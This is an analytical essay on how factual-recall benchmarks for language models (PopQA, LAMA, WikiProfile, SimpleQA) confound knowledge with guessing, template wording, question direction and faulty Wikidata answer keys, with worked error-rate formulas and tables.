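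Llama's results on PopQA only partly fit this classification. Capitals and countries are near the top of the table and birthplaces are at the bottom, as expected. But the model correctly answered only 15% of the questions about occupations and 21% of those about genres, less than the 23% for authors, whose names are much harder to guess. Having few possible answers helps only if the model guesses, and a chat model may decline to answer when the person is obscure. The guess also has to match the answer key, which would have marked "judge" wrong for George Rankin.

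Li found that wrong answers reached 37% to 47% on questions about founding years, compared with less than 1% on capitals. A model that doesn't decline to answer can always give a plausible year, because any four-digit number in a sensible range looks like an answer. But with about 500 candidate years, a blind guess has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being right.

The contrast with capitals exaggerates the effect of guessing. Li's example question about capitals asks about Norway and belongs to the easiest of the seven tiers, where almost every model knows the answer. The figure of under 1% is probably due mostly to knowledge. The capitals of obscure provinces would be a better comparison, because the models would have to guess in both relations.

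### Guessing from names

A name often contains a clue to the answer. Petroni and colleagues reported that BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, had a score on LAMA comparable to that of a database extracted automatically from text. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) argued in *E-BERT* that much of this apparent knowledge came from guessing answers based on names.

BERT gave the correct native language for only one of five French-speaking actors, Jean Marais. It answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. The wrong answers, except perhaps Albanian, fit the sound of the actors' names better than the facts of their lives.

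To measure how much names had helped, Poerner and colleagues removed two groups of questions from LAMA. In the first, the subject's name contained the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". These made up 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. In the second, a person's name hinted at the answer. The researchers prompted BERT to predict which language, country or city each part of the name was common in, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among the top three predictions. This removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

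The score of BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, fell from 29.2% to 22.3% without the first group and to 20.2% without both. To check whether the deleted questions were simply easier, the researchers built a version of BERT that received a list of numbers representing the entity, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, instead of its name. That version's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining questions were not much harder for a model that couldn't use names. Still, BERT must have learned some of the deleted facts from its training text, which may well have mentioned that Jean Marais spoke French. The drop of nine points is therefore best read as an upper estimate of what names contributed.

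These results may also explain why the nine small models did so well in Japanese on native languages and manufacturers, two of the relations where the answer is easiest to guess from the subject's name.

Later models guess from names too. When Mallen and colleagues asked GPT-3 what country Pierre, the capital of South Dakota, is in, it answered France. They also found that accuracy on the capital questions in EntityQuestions was high for famous places, lower for moderately known ones and high again for obscure ones. Many of the obscure places had names that contained the answer, such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. A researcher who looked only at the obscure places would overestimate how much the model knew about them.

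Newer models are, if anything, better at guessing nationality from a name. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave language models only a person's name and asked them to choose among 99 nationalities. The models did better than six systems trained specifically for the task, and their wrong answers were usually still in the right part of the world. The study shows that models can make such guesses, but it didn't test whether they do so when someone asks them for a fact.

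The near misses also suggest why it matters how specific an answer must be. A model may be able to infer from a surname that someone is probably Japanese, which is enough to answer a question about nationality. The surname helps much less with PopQA's birthplace questions, which require a city. This could be one reason Llama answered so few of them correctly.

Questions that ask *for* a person's name are also harder, at least for GPT-4o. SimpleQA is a test of factual recall, and 1,041 of its 4,326 questions have a person as the answer. In *NameBERT* (2026), GPT-4o got 33.6% of these right. Its score on the full test was 38% to 40%, which implies 39% to 42% on the other questions. The difference is modest, perhaps because most of the other questions are hard to guess too. GPT-4o's wrong names were spread over 12 ethnic groups in much the same proportions as the correct ones. This is consistent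 with GPT-4o using hints in the question about the person's origin, but similar overall proportions don't show that each wrong name came from the same group as the correct one.

### Guessing the most common answer

If the subject's name offers no clue, a model can guess the most common answer for the relation. Mallen and colleagues saw models do this with questions about colour, often answering "red". How often such guesses are right depends on how unevenly the answers are distributed in the test.

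In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured how often answers repeat in LAMA. On average, a relation's most common answer was correct for 22% of its questions, and its five most common answers covered 48%. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the relation's most common answer would have scored 22%. BERT-large scored 30.4% in their run, only about eight points more.

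A second question set, WIKI-UNI, covers the same 41 relations as LAMA, but each answer is equally frequent within its relation. The five most common correct answers cover only 8% of the questions. BERT's five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its replies, compared with 58% on LAMA, and its score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

Some of that fall may instead have occurred because evening out the answers replaces many questions about London or Paris with questions about less familiar places, which BERT would answer less accurately anyway. The better evidence is that BERT's answers depended little on the subject. Cao and colleagues hid the subject, leaving only something like "___ was born in ___", and compared BERT's predictions with those it made when the subject was included. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between the two was above 0.6.

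The same habit produced a strange result for work locations. The sensible template, "[subject] used to work in ___", gave 11% correct answers. Replacing it with "[subject] was born in ___" raised this to 40%. The second template is about the wrong fact, but the cities BERT associates with it happened to match the test's answers more often. A researcher who chose templates by their scores would have picked it and concluded that BERT knew where people worked.

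The formula for guessing gives a rough idea of how much BERT had stored. Solving it for k gives

k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

If BERT's guesses on LAMA were right 22% of the time, its score of 30.4% implies that it had stored about 11% of the facts. On WIKI-UNI, where always giving the most common answer would succeed only 1.7% of the time, its score of 16.5% implies that it had stored 15%. Both figures are approximate, because BERT didn't always guess the most common answer, but they are far below its published score on LAMA.

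BERT is far smaller than today's models, so these numbers don't measure how much factual knowledge today's models contain. But the incentive to guess common answers remains. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compares questions about films, songs and basketball, and finds that models lean most towards popular answers on basketball, where they are least accurate. We would expect this if models fall back on well-known names when they lack the fact.

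A well-known name isn't necessarily a plausible answer. Abdallah and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how plausible each wrong option in their multiple-choice questions was, and the ratings correlated at only about 0.2 with the options' popularity. But GPT-4o had proposed the options as believable wrong answers, so implausible ones were missing, and the correlation might be higher across all possible answers.

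### Separating guesses from knowledge

Asking the same question repeatedly, as Yang and colleagues did, filters out lucky guesses but not consistent ones. A model that picks a birthplace at random from a list of cities will rarely be right seven times out of ten, but one that infers French from the name Jean Marais will give the same answer all ten times and pass.

Their counts give weak evidence of the random kind. The share of questions that were neither known nor unknown was highest for religion (13%) and country (11%), compared with 5% overall. Both relations have few likely answers, and a model that switches between two of them would be right about half the time. But sport also has few likely answers, and its share was only 3%.

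Popularity offers another way to tell guesses from knowledge. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) takes relations such as birthplace and citizenship and discards every subject whose Wikipedia page averaged more than 1,000 views in 2019, on the grounds that a model has probably memorised facts about such subjects. It treats the model's predictions for the remaining subjects as guesses. This is an untested assumption, and it is now a poor one, because the strongest models in Li's ranking answer many questions about obscure entities that they could hardly have got right by guessing.

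Test questions can also be written so that a guess isn't enough. For this reason, Li asks for evidence as well as a field in questions about computer scientists. Otherwise, a model whose training data never mentioned Dan Schatzberg could answer "computer architecture", a popular field, and get full credit. Li also left out machine-learning researchers, partly because their field is too easy to guess.

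Gekhman and colleagues took the strictest approach, dropping both the guessable relations and those where the expected answer is ambiguous, such as birthplace, which could mean a city or a country. Only five of the 24 relations remained: spouse, child, author, manufacturer and record label. They left out child to save computing time, because it overlaps with spouse, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses the other four. Manufacturer counts as hard to guess because there are so many companies, but Poerner and colleagues found that the subject's name contained the answer 81% of the time for this relation. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also removed every question that contained its own answer.

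## Do the wording and direction of a question change the result?

A model that has stored a fact may still fail to produce it if the question uses unfamiliar words or reverses the direction in which the model learned the fact. This matters especially for tests built from templates, since one template sets the wording and direction of every question about a relation.

### Early models depended heavily on the template

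The older evidence comes from BERT. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for better templates than those Petroni and colleagues wrote by hand for LAMA. They collected Wikipedia sentences containing both the subject and object of a triple and kept the words connecting the two. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They then used a separate set of triples to find which template worked best for each relation.

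The best single templates raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large's from 32.3% to 39.4%. Combining answers from several templates raised them to 39.6% and 43.9%. Some of the changes in wording were as small as replacing "plays in" with "plays at", which added 23 percentage points for athletes' positions. For religion, "[subject] who converted to ___" scored 60 points higher than "[subject] is affiliated with the ___ religion".

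A template can score well by steering the model towards common answers, as "was born in" did for work locations, so a higher score doesn't necessarily show that BERT had already learned these facts. Jiang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives every distinct answer equal weight, so that repeating a common answer adds little. By this measure, the best single templates didn't improve BERT-base's score at all, and combining templates raised it only from 22.8% to 26.6%. A good part of the improvement in the ordinary score therefore probably came from questions with common answers.

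Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured how often BERT changed its answer when the template changed. Their collection, ParaRel, covers 38 relations with 328 templates that experts wrote or checked by hand. For each fact, they compared every pair of templates and calculated the share of pairs that produced the same answer, right or wrong.

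BERT-large gave the same answer in 61% of the pairs of paraphrases, even though it could choose only among answers that occur in the relation. It was much more consistent on capitals (92%) than on owners (44%). For Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, it correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam but completed "is native to" with Madagascar.

With the original LAMA templates, BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right in this test. It got 65.7% right with at least one template and 29.5% right with all of them. Correct guesses can make both of the last two figures overstate what the model had stored. A relation has almost nine templates on average, so a model that guesses has several chances to get a fact right at least once. A program that always gave a relation's most common answer would be perfectly consistent across templates and would get 23.1% of the facts right with all of them.

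### Separating storage from recall

BERT was never trained to answer questions, so newer models may not share its trouble with templates. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 with WikiProfile, a set of questions designed to show whether a model answers wrongly because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because it couldn't retrieve a fact it had stored (a lost key).

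WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts taken from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles instead of Wikidata, with ten questions for each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. For the first question, the model receives the article's text up to the word "bassist" and must continue it. For the second, it receives nearly the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name.

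The next four questions come without the article. Two are "direct", meaning they ask for the entity that comes later in the text, here Paterson. The other two are "reverse" and ask for the band. Each direction has one wording close to the article's and one more casual wording, such as "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

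Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning switched on and eight times without, which produced more than four million replies. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded them. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct replies and i the number of incorrect ones. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the article's text, answered without reasoning.
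- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the text, so in both wordings and both directions.

The table gives the results for some of the models. The last column counts a fact if the model knew it in either condition.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
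| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts but recalled fewer than two thirds of them without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models fail mainly at recall. The smallest Gemma model had not encoded most of the facts.

The 95% figure may be somewhat too high, because a model could infer an answer from the article's text and seem to have encoded the fact. The smallest model scored 14%, so the text doesn't make the answers obvious, but a stronger model could infer more from the same paragraph.

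The two definitions also widen the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model needs only one success in two to encode a fact but four in four to know it. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, well above the stricter figure of 62%. The stricter figure is a reasonable standard for reliable knowledge, but it isn't comparable with accuracy on PopQA, which asks about each fact once.

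### Are rare facts missing or just hard to recall?

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning, a gap of 21 points. These figures suggest that a strong model has stored most of the rarer facts but has trouble recalling them, whereas the usual explanation for the popularity effect is that models never stored them.

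Here the definitions matter even more. Suppose a model answers any question about a popular fact correctly with a probability of 95% and any question about a rare fact with a probability of 85%, and that its successes are independent of each other. The chance of at least one success in two is then

1 − 0.05² = 99.8% for popular facts and 1 − 0.15² = 97.8% for rare ones,

while the chance of four successes in four is

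0.95⁴ = 81% for popular facts and 0.85⁴ = 52% for rare ones.

The same 10-point difference per question produces a gap of 2 points in one measure and 29 in the other, although this imaginary model has no special problem with recall. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the distortion in WikiProfile must be smaller. But the gaps of 5 and 21 points are not on the same scale, and some of the difference between them comes from the definitions.

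Every fact in WikiProfile, including the rare ones, appears in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and Calderon and colleagues describe these facts as relatively prominent. On the hardest tier of Li's test, missing facts may well be the larger problem.

### What does rewording do to newer models?

Calderon and colleagues tested whether wording affected the WikiProfile results by comparing success rates on the close and casual wordings. They did this for each of the 13 models, with and without reasoning, on direct questions, reverse questions, and the multiple-choice versions of both, for a total of 104 statistical tests. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

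This is good evidence against a large effect of wording on the overall score, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because the correction is strict. Each of the 104 results needs a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) below about 0.0001 to count as significant. A difference of two percentage points in one model would probably not meet that threshold. The tests also compare totals, so they can't detect a rewording that makes a model lose some correct answers and gain equally many others.

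In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at results for individual questions as well as totals. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write several paraphrases of each question, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs of wordings and agreed that both had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers set the models they tested to always pick the most likely next word, so that random word choice would not cause differences in the answers.

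The table shows some of their results on 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, the test of factual recall. Each reply received a verdict of correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Changed verdict" is the share of questions where the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all the wordings.

| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, average of all wordings | Changed verdict | At least two verdicts |
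|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 1.1% | 0.9% | 21.8% | 47.2% |

The overall results agree with WikiProfile's. For all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, average accuracy across different wordings of SimpleQA questions stayed within 2.4 points of accuracy on the original wording. Results on individual questions were much less stable, and the researchers describe models alternating between correct and incorrect answers.

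That description can't be right for the weaker models on SimpleQA. The smallest Qwen model in the table was correct on 1.1% of the original questions, and "correct" was the most common verdict on 0.6%. Correct answers can therefore account for at most 1.7 of the 21.8 points. The other 20 or so points come from the model switching between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1, which is right far more often and seldom declines to answer, probably switched more between right and wrong answers.

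PopQA's script doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so its score would stay the same if a model switched from one to the other, even though the error rate would change. WikiProfile doesn't measure this switch either, because g(q) leaves out replies that don't attempt an answer. A change in wording could therefore make a model guess more often without changing its WikiProfile results.

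In another experiment, Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to paraphrase SimpleQA questions themselves before answering them. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its conditional hallucination rate rose from 44% to 78%. The researchers count this as an improvement because accuracy went up, but for someone interested in truthfulness the result is much worse. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and GPT-4o gave fewer correct and fewer wrong answers.

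Other studies also find that rewording a question can change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of models consistently chose the same answer when researchers paraphrased benchmark questions. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models were usually more consistent, but not perfectly consistent. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a system trained to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make models fail. Its success shows that such paraphrases exist, but it doesn't show how often ordinary rewording causes an error.

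Some apparent effects of wording come from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 versions of the instructions. Gemma 2's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the versions when a program compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When another model graded its written replies, the standard deviation was half a point. PopQA's grading is also rigid. Its script reads only the first 15 tokens, so a template that leads a model to start with a long preamble could lower the model's score.

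Hua and colleagues also had people grade GPT-4.1 mini's replies to 50 SimpleQA questions, and 88% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 versions of the instructions. This figure is inflated because the model gets most SimpleQA questions wrong however they are asked. A measure of agreement that corrects for this was still high, at 0.79 out of 1. But the researchers reworded only the instructions, not the questions.

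### Why this doesn't clear the templates

The small effect of wording on totals is more reassuring for tests that phrase each question separately than for tests built from templates. In WikiProfile and in the study by Faghih and colleagues, a model reworded each question separately, so a helpful paraphrase of one question could offset a clumsy paraphrase of another. A clumsy template, however, affects every question about its relation in the same direction, and in PopQA one template covers as many as 1,999 questions.

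The WikiProfile questions were also prepared much more carefully than typical template questions. The researchers began with 5,000 candidate facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, added details where a question was ambiguous, and then tried to answer them using Google Search. The researchers dropped a fact if the search turned up several possible answers to any of its questions. Fewer than half of the candidates passed all the checks. A template can't add the detail a particular subject needs, such as which George Rankin the question is about. When Li reviewed 557 questions drawn from Wikidata, 64 had to be rewritten to name a country or region.

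This evidence doesn't show that a clumsy template would move a 2026 model's score by 60 points, as it did for BERT on religion. A model trained on millions of questions should cope better with odd phrasing, but the null result in WikiProfile doesn't test whether it does. A better test would replace the template for a whole relation and compare the scores, which would take little effort.

### Asking for the fact in reverse

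Direction had a clearer effect than wording in WikiProfile. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions correctly for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions.

This is a mild form of the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learns that Alice's husband is Bob but can't identify Bob's wife. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on facts in only one direction, and it had almost no success when tested in the other direction. A change to the training data raised its success rate to 50%. GPT-5's gap is only nine points, probably because many facts appear in ordinary text in both directions.

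Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that the models have the association in both directions. Their evidence is that, in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones and were easier for nine models.

That evidence is weaker than it seems, because once "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can check whether the band had a bassist called Bobby Paterson, which is the direct form of the fact. It could then choose correctly without any association from Paterson to the band. The result does show that models that fail a reverse question often have the fact in some form, so the failure isn't simply due to missing information.

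Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models store the two directions of a fact separately. The training methods they studied for reducing the reversal curse worked only if training had made the model predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. The models' internal representations also looked more like two entries than one fact that can be read both ways.

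In WikiProfile, too, a correct answer in one direction was only a weak sign that GPT-5 could answer in the other. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9% correctly when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. It knew about 65%, meaning that it answered correctly in both directions. That is much closer to the 61% expected if success in the two directions were unrelated (0.829 × 0.74) than to the 74% expected if GPT-5 could also answer directly every fact that it could answer in reverse.

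Popularity also affects direction. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) took Wikidata facts whose relations hold in both directions (siblings, spouses, twin towns and shared borders) and asked open models whether each fact was true when stated each way. The training text for two of the models, from the OLMo family, is public, so the researchers could count how often each name appeared in it instead of relying on a proxy.

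The OLMo models recognised facts more readily when the question put a very frequent entity first and a rare one second. One model, for example, accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. When both entities were frequent, direction made no significant difference. But the comparison uses only true statements, so a tendency to accept statements that begin with a famous name would produce the same pattern.

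Test questions built from a knowledge base nearly always go from subject to object, because most relations have no usable reverse. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping the two entities doesn't always produce a valid question. "What is George Rankin's occupation?" would become "Who is a politician?", which has far too many correct answers.

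PopQA contains one pair of opposite relations, "capital" and "capital of". In the counts by Yang and colleagues, Llama did clearly better on "capital". Direction may explain part of that gap, but the two sets cover different places, and the towns in the "capital of" set are probably more obscure than the countries and regions in the "capital" set.

### Letting the model reason first

Reasoning before answering helped most where recall was weakest. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't recall without it. It narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5.

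These are simple facts that need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Calderon and colleagues think it helps the model find what it has stored. As evidence, they note that reasoning recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. The models also became more consistent across the eight replies, which wouldn't happen if reasoning only produced a wider variety of guesses. Another possibility is that the model generates several candidate answers and checks each in the easier direction, as it could with multiple-choice options. Both explanations require the fact to be stored in some form.

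The Gemma models, which received only an instruction to think step by step, behaved differently. The three larger ones more often gave at least one correct answer in eight replies, but less often got most of the eight right. This does look like a wider variety of guesses.

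## How often is the answer key wrong or the question ambiguous?

Sometimes a true reply is marked wrong because of a fault in the answer key or the question, as when "judge" is rejected as George Rankin's occupation. Each of these cases raises the measured error rate.

### Six kinds of fault

The table gives a real example of each kind. All but the last come from Li, who checked his test's obscure Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and other sources. The last comes from *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026), a program that writes questions for AI agents with web access.

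| Fault | Key or question | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | Makran Medical College dates from 2015 | Wikipedia gives 2017 |
| Outdated entry | Roku has its headquarters in Los Gatos | The company moved to San Jose in 2019 |
| Incomplete list of answers | One founder of the Cinémathèque de Tanger | It had three |
| Shared name | "In what year was Putnam founded?" | Putnam could be a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida |
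| Contested fact | Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, belongs to Vietnam | China and the Philippines claim it too |
| Distorted relation | An organism "produces" a compound | Wikidata records only that the compound occurs in the organism |

Some errors recur throughout a relation. For sculptures, Wikidata often lists the foundry that cast the bronze as the "creator", so it credits Alberto Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* to Susse Frères. For films, the "screenwriter" is sometimes a person who worked on the original story. The entry for *Lady Snowblood* names Kazuo Kamimura, who illustrated the manga, instead of Norio Osada, who wrote the script. Such errors make one relation look harder than another, and a researcher may mistake the difference for a gap in the model's knowledge.

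Other errors are introduced when the test is built from the database. Wikidata correctly gives 1947 as the founding year of the George Eastman Museum, but Li's software used 1905, the building's date. Checking only Wikidata's accuracy would not have revealed the mistake.

An outdated key favours models with older training text. If the key gives Roku's 2018 location, a model that learned of the company's later move fails. In WebQSP, a widely used question set from 2016, one question asks who is president of Peru "now". Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* that the key still gives Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016.

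Whether a shared name makes a question ambiguous depends on the relation the question asks about. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, searched Wikidata for names that belong to several entities, such as Abe Lincoln, the name of both a president and a trombonist. "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" points to the trombonist, but "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" fits both men. To get questions with one right answer, they kept a relation only if a single bearer of the name had an entry for it. For people, this left usable questions about roughly two-thirds of the bearers.

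PopQA has no such safeguard. When two people share a name, its questions about birthplace or occupation hardly ever make clear which one is meant, because everyone has a birthplace and nearly everyone in Wikidata has a listed occupation.

### What the audits found

Zhang and colleagues reported the highest fault rate. They inspected 1,180 questions and their answers from 16 sets built on knowledge bases, and judged 57% correct on average. The share ranged from 20% for MetaQA, a set about films, to almost 99% for FreebaseQA.

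The audit's average is a poor guide to PopQA, because many of the audited sets contain complicated questions that combine several facts, and some of the questions didn't come from templates. WebQSP took its questions from Google's search suggestions, and paid workers supplied the answers. The audit counted wrong answers and also bad questions, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?", which has no factual answer. Most sets had a sample of 60 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The audit still shows that researchers can use a poor answer key for years. Zhang and colleagues found only 52% of the WebQSP sample correct, and about 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 relied on that set, its successor CWQ or both.

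DRBENCHER questions are complicated too. Each describes an entity without naming it, and the agent must identify the entity, look up its properties and do a calculation. Seven experienced annotators reviewed 354 questions, with two assigned to each of the five subject areas. After one of the researchers settled the disagreements, 76% of the questions counted as valid. Of the 86 faulty ones, 30 (35%) had wrong or outdated data and 24 (28%) had an ambiguous description. In another 19, the language model that wrote the questions had invented or distorted something, and in seven of those it had changed "found in" to "produced by".

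The figure for outdated data depends heavily on the choice of subjects. Financial questions account for 22 of the 30 cases, because company figures change every quarter. In the other four areas, only 8 of 250 questions (about 3%) had outdated data.

Annotators also disagree about which questions are faulty. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 76% of the questions they both judged, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because most questions are valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.30. Lee and colleagues report that most disagreements concerned ambiguity and distorted wording, and few concerned outdated data. The choice of annotators therefore affects an audit's count of ambiguous questions more than its count of false entries.

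The closest match to PopQA is *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026), a set of multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, each asking for a single Wikidata fact. GPT-4o, with web search, labelled 3,600 of the candidate questions as correct, ambiguous or incorrect, and it labelled 13.3% as ambiguous. People separately labelled 700 of the questions and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of them.

Both this audit and Li's report results by relation. Li's figures are the shares of entries that passed a check against the web, mostly for very obscure entities, while the PolyFact figures are the shares of ambiguous questions.

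| Relation | Passed Li's check | Ambiguous in PolyFact |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth of a river | 100% | – |
| Founding year | about 95% | – |
| Country | 75–100% | 6% |
| Founder | 75% | – |
| Film director | 67–100% | 20% |
| Screenwriter | 50% | – |
| Headquarters | 25% | – |
| Country of origin | – | 35% |
| Genre | – | 25% |
| Place of birth | – | 25% |
| Place of death | – | 8% |
| Author | – | 3% |

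The ranking is plausible at both ends, since companies move and rivers don't. But each percentage rests on very few cases. Li mentions about 120 web checks in all, although the counts for the separate rounds add up to 149. The ranking by relation uses four rounds with a total of 93 checks, or about nine per relation. If two of eight headquarters entries had passed, for instance, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

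PolyFact's samples are also smaller than they look. The number of questions per relation is always a multiple of 12, so the 3,600 questions are probably 300 facts in 12 languages. The 35% for country of origin would then be based on 14 facts. Small samples may also explain why birthplaces seem three times as ambiguous as places of death, even though shared names should affect both.

Li reports that about 12% of the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers had an ambiguous name, but he seems to have divided by the number of Wikidata questions in all seven tiers. His figure matches the 64 questions he rewrote out of 557, the total for all seven. The three hardest tiers contain 341, so if all 64 were in those tiers, the share would be 19%.

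Questions about directors, screenwriters, genres and birthplaces make up 43% of PopQA, and at least one of the two audits found problems with each of these relations. But faulty keys don't explain why Llama-3.1-8B did worst on birthplaces. Even if true answers to a quarter of those questions were marked wrong, the share that Llama answers correctly would rise only from 5.7% to 7.6%, still the lowest of the 16 relations.

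The result for screenwriters is less clear. If half the answer keys were wrong, Llama's score on screenwriter questions would rise from 17% to 34%, well above its score on directors. That correction is probably too large, because Li looked at more obscure films and PopQA accepts every screenwriter that Wikidata lists. Still, small gaps in score between relations are not safe to interpret until someone has checked the keys.

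### What faults do to the error rate

Let e be the true error rate, the share of questions that a model answers falsely, and let b be the share of questions whose key rejects the true answer. Suppose for now that the model always answers, that it is equally good on both kinds of question, and that it never happens to give the false answer in the key. It then fails a share e of the sound questions and all of the faulty ones, so

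measured error rate = (1 − b)e + b

The model actually gave a true answer to a share b(1 − e) of all questions but got no credit for it. Dividing by the measured rate gives the share of counted errors that are false:

false share = b(1 − e) / ((1 − b)e + b)

The table shows the results when 5% of the keys are faulty.

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Counted errors that are false |
|---|---|---|
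| 30% | 33.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 3% | 7.9% | 62% |

An answer key that is good enough for a weak model can therefore be nearly useless for a strong one. Faults in the test barely change the measured error rate of a model that is wrong 30% of the time. But when a model is wrong only 3% of the time, most of its counted errors are mistakes in the test, and reading them to learn why the model hallucinates will mostly reveal problems with Wikidata.

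Comparisons between models are more reliable. If two models always answer, the formula multiplies the difference between their error rates by 1 − b and leaves their order unchanged. True rates of 3% and 6% become 7.9% and 10.7%, so the better model still has the lower rate, but it no longer seems to make half as many errors.

Some evidence of how often answer keys are wrong comes from other kinds of test. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. Correcting the labels in two of the image sets didn't change the ranking of the models.

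They also found that larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. Something similar could happen with facts if Wikidata and a model's training text contain the same mistake, because a model that repeats it gets credit for a false statement. A faulty key can therefore also make a model look more truthful than it is, which the formula doesn't account for.

Abstentions complicate the comparison further. A faulty key turns true answers into errors, but it can't turn "I don't know" into one. If c is the share of questions that a model answers truthfully, then

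measured error rate = e + bc

which is the earlier formula when c = 1 − e. Take two models that both answer 10% of the questions falsely. One answers the other 90% truthfully, while the other answers 40% truthfully and declines the remaining 50%. With b at 5%, their measured error rates are 14.5% and 12%. The first model knows more than twice as much and states no more falsehoods, yet it looks less truthful.

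### Faults that look like an effect of popularity

If faults are more common among obscure entities, they can create an effect of popularity where none exists. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions falsely whether the entity is famous or obscure. If 2% of the keys for famous entities are faulty and 15% of those for obscure ones, the measured error rates are

0.98 × 10% + 2% = 11.8% and 0.85 × 10% + 15% = 23.5%

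The error rate seems to double, and the whole difference comes from the test.

Shared names are one reason to expect this pattern. When a question could refer to two people, the sensible guess is the better-known one, so a question about the other leads a well-informed model to the wrong person. Chen and colleagues saw the same bias in search systems, even though their questions contained enough information to identify the right person. The best system ranked the right page first for 77% of the questions about the most popular bearer of a name and 59% of those about the others.

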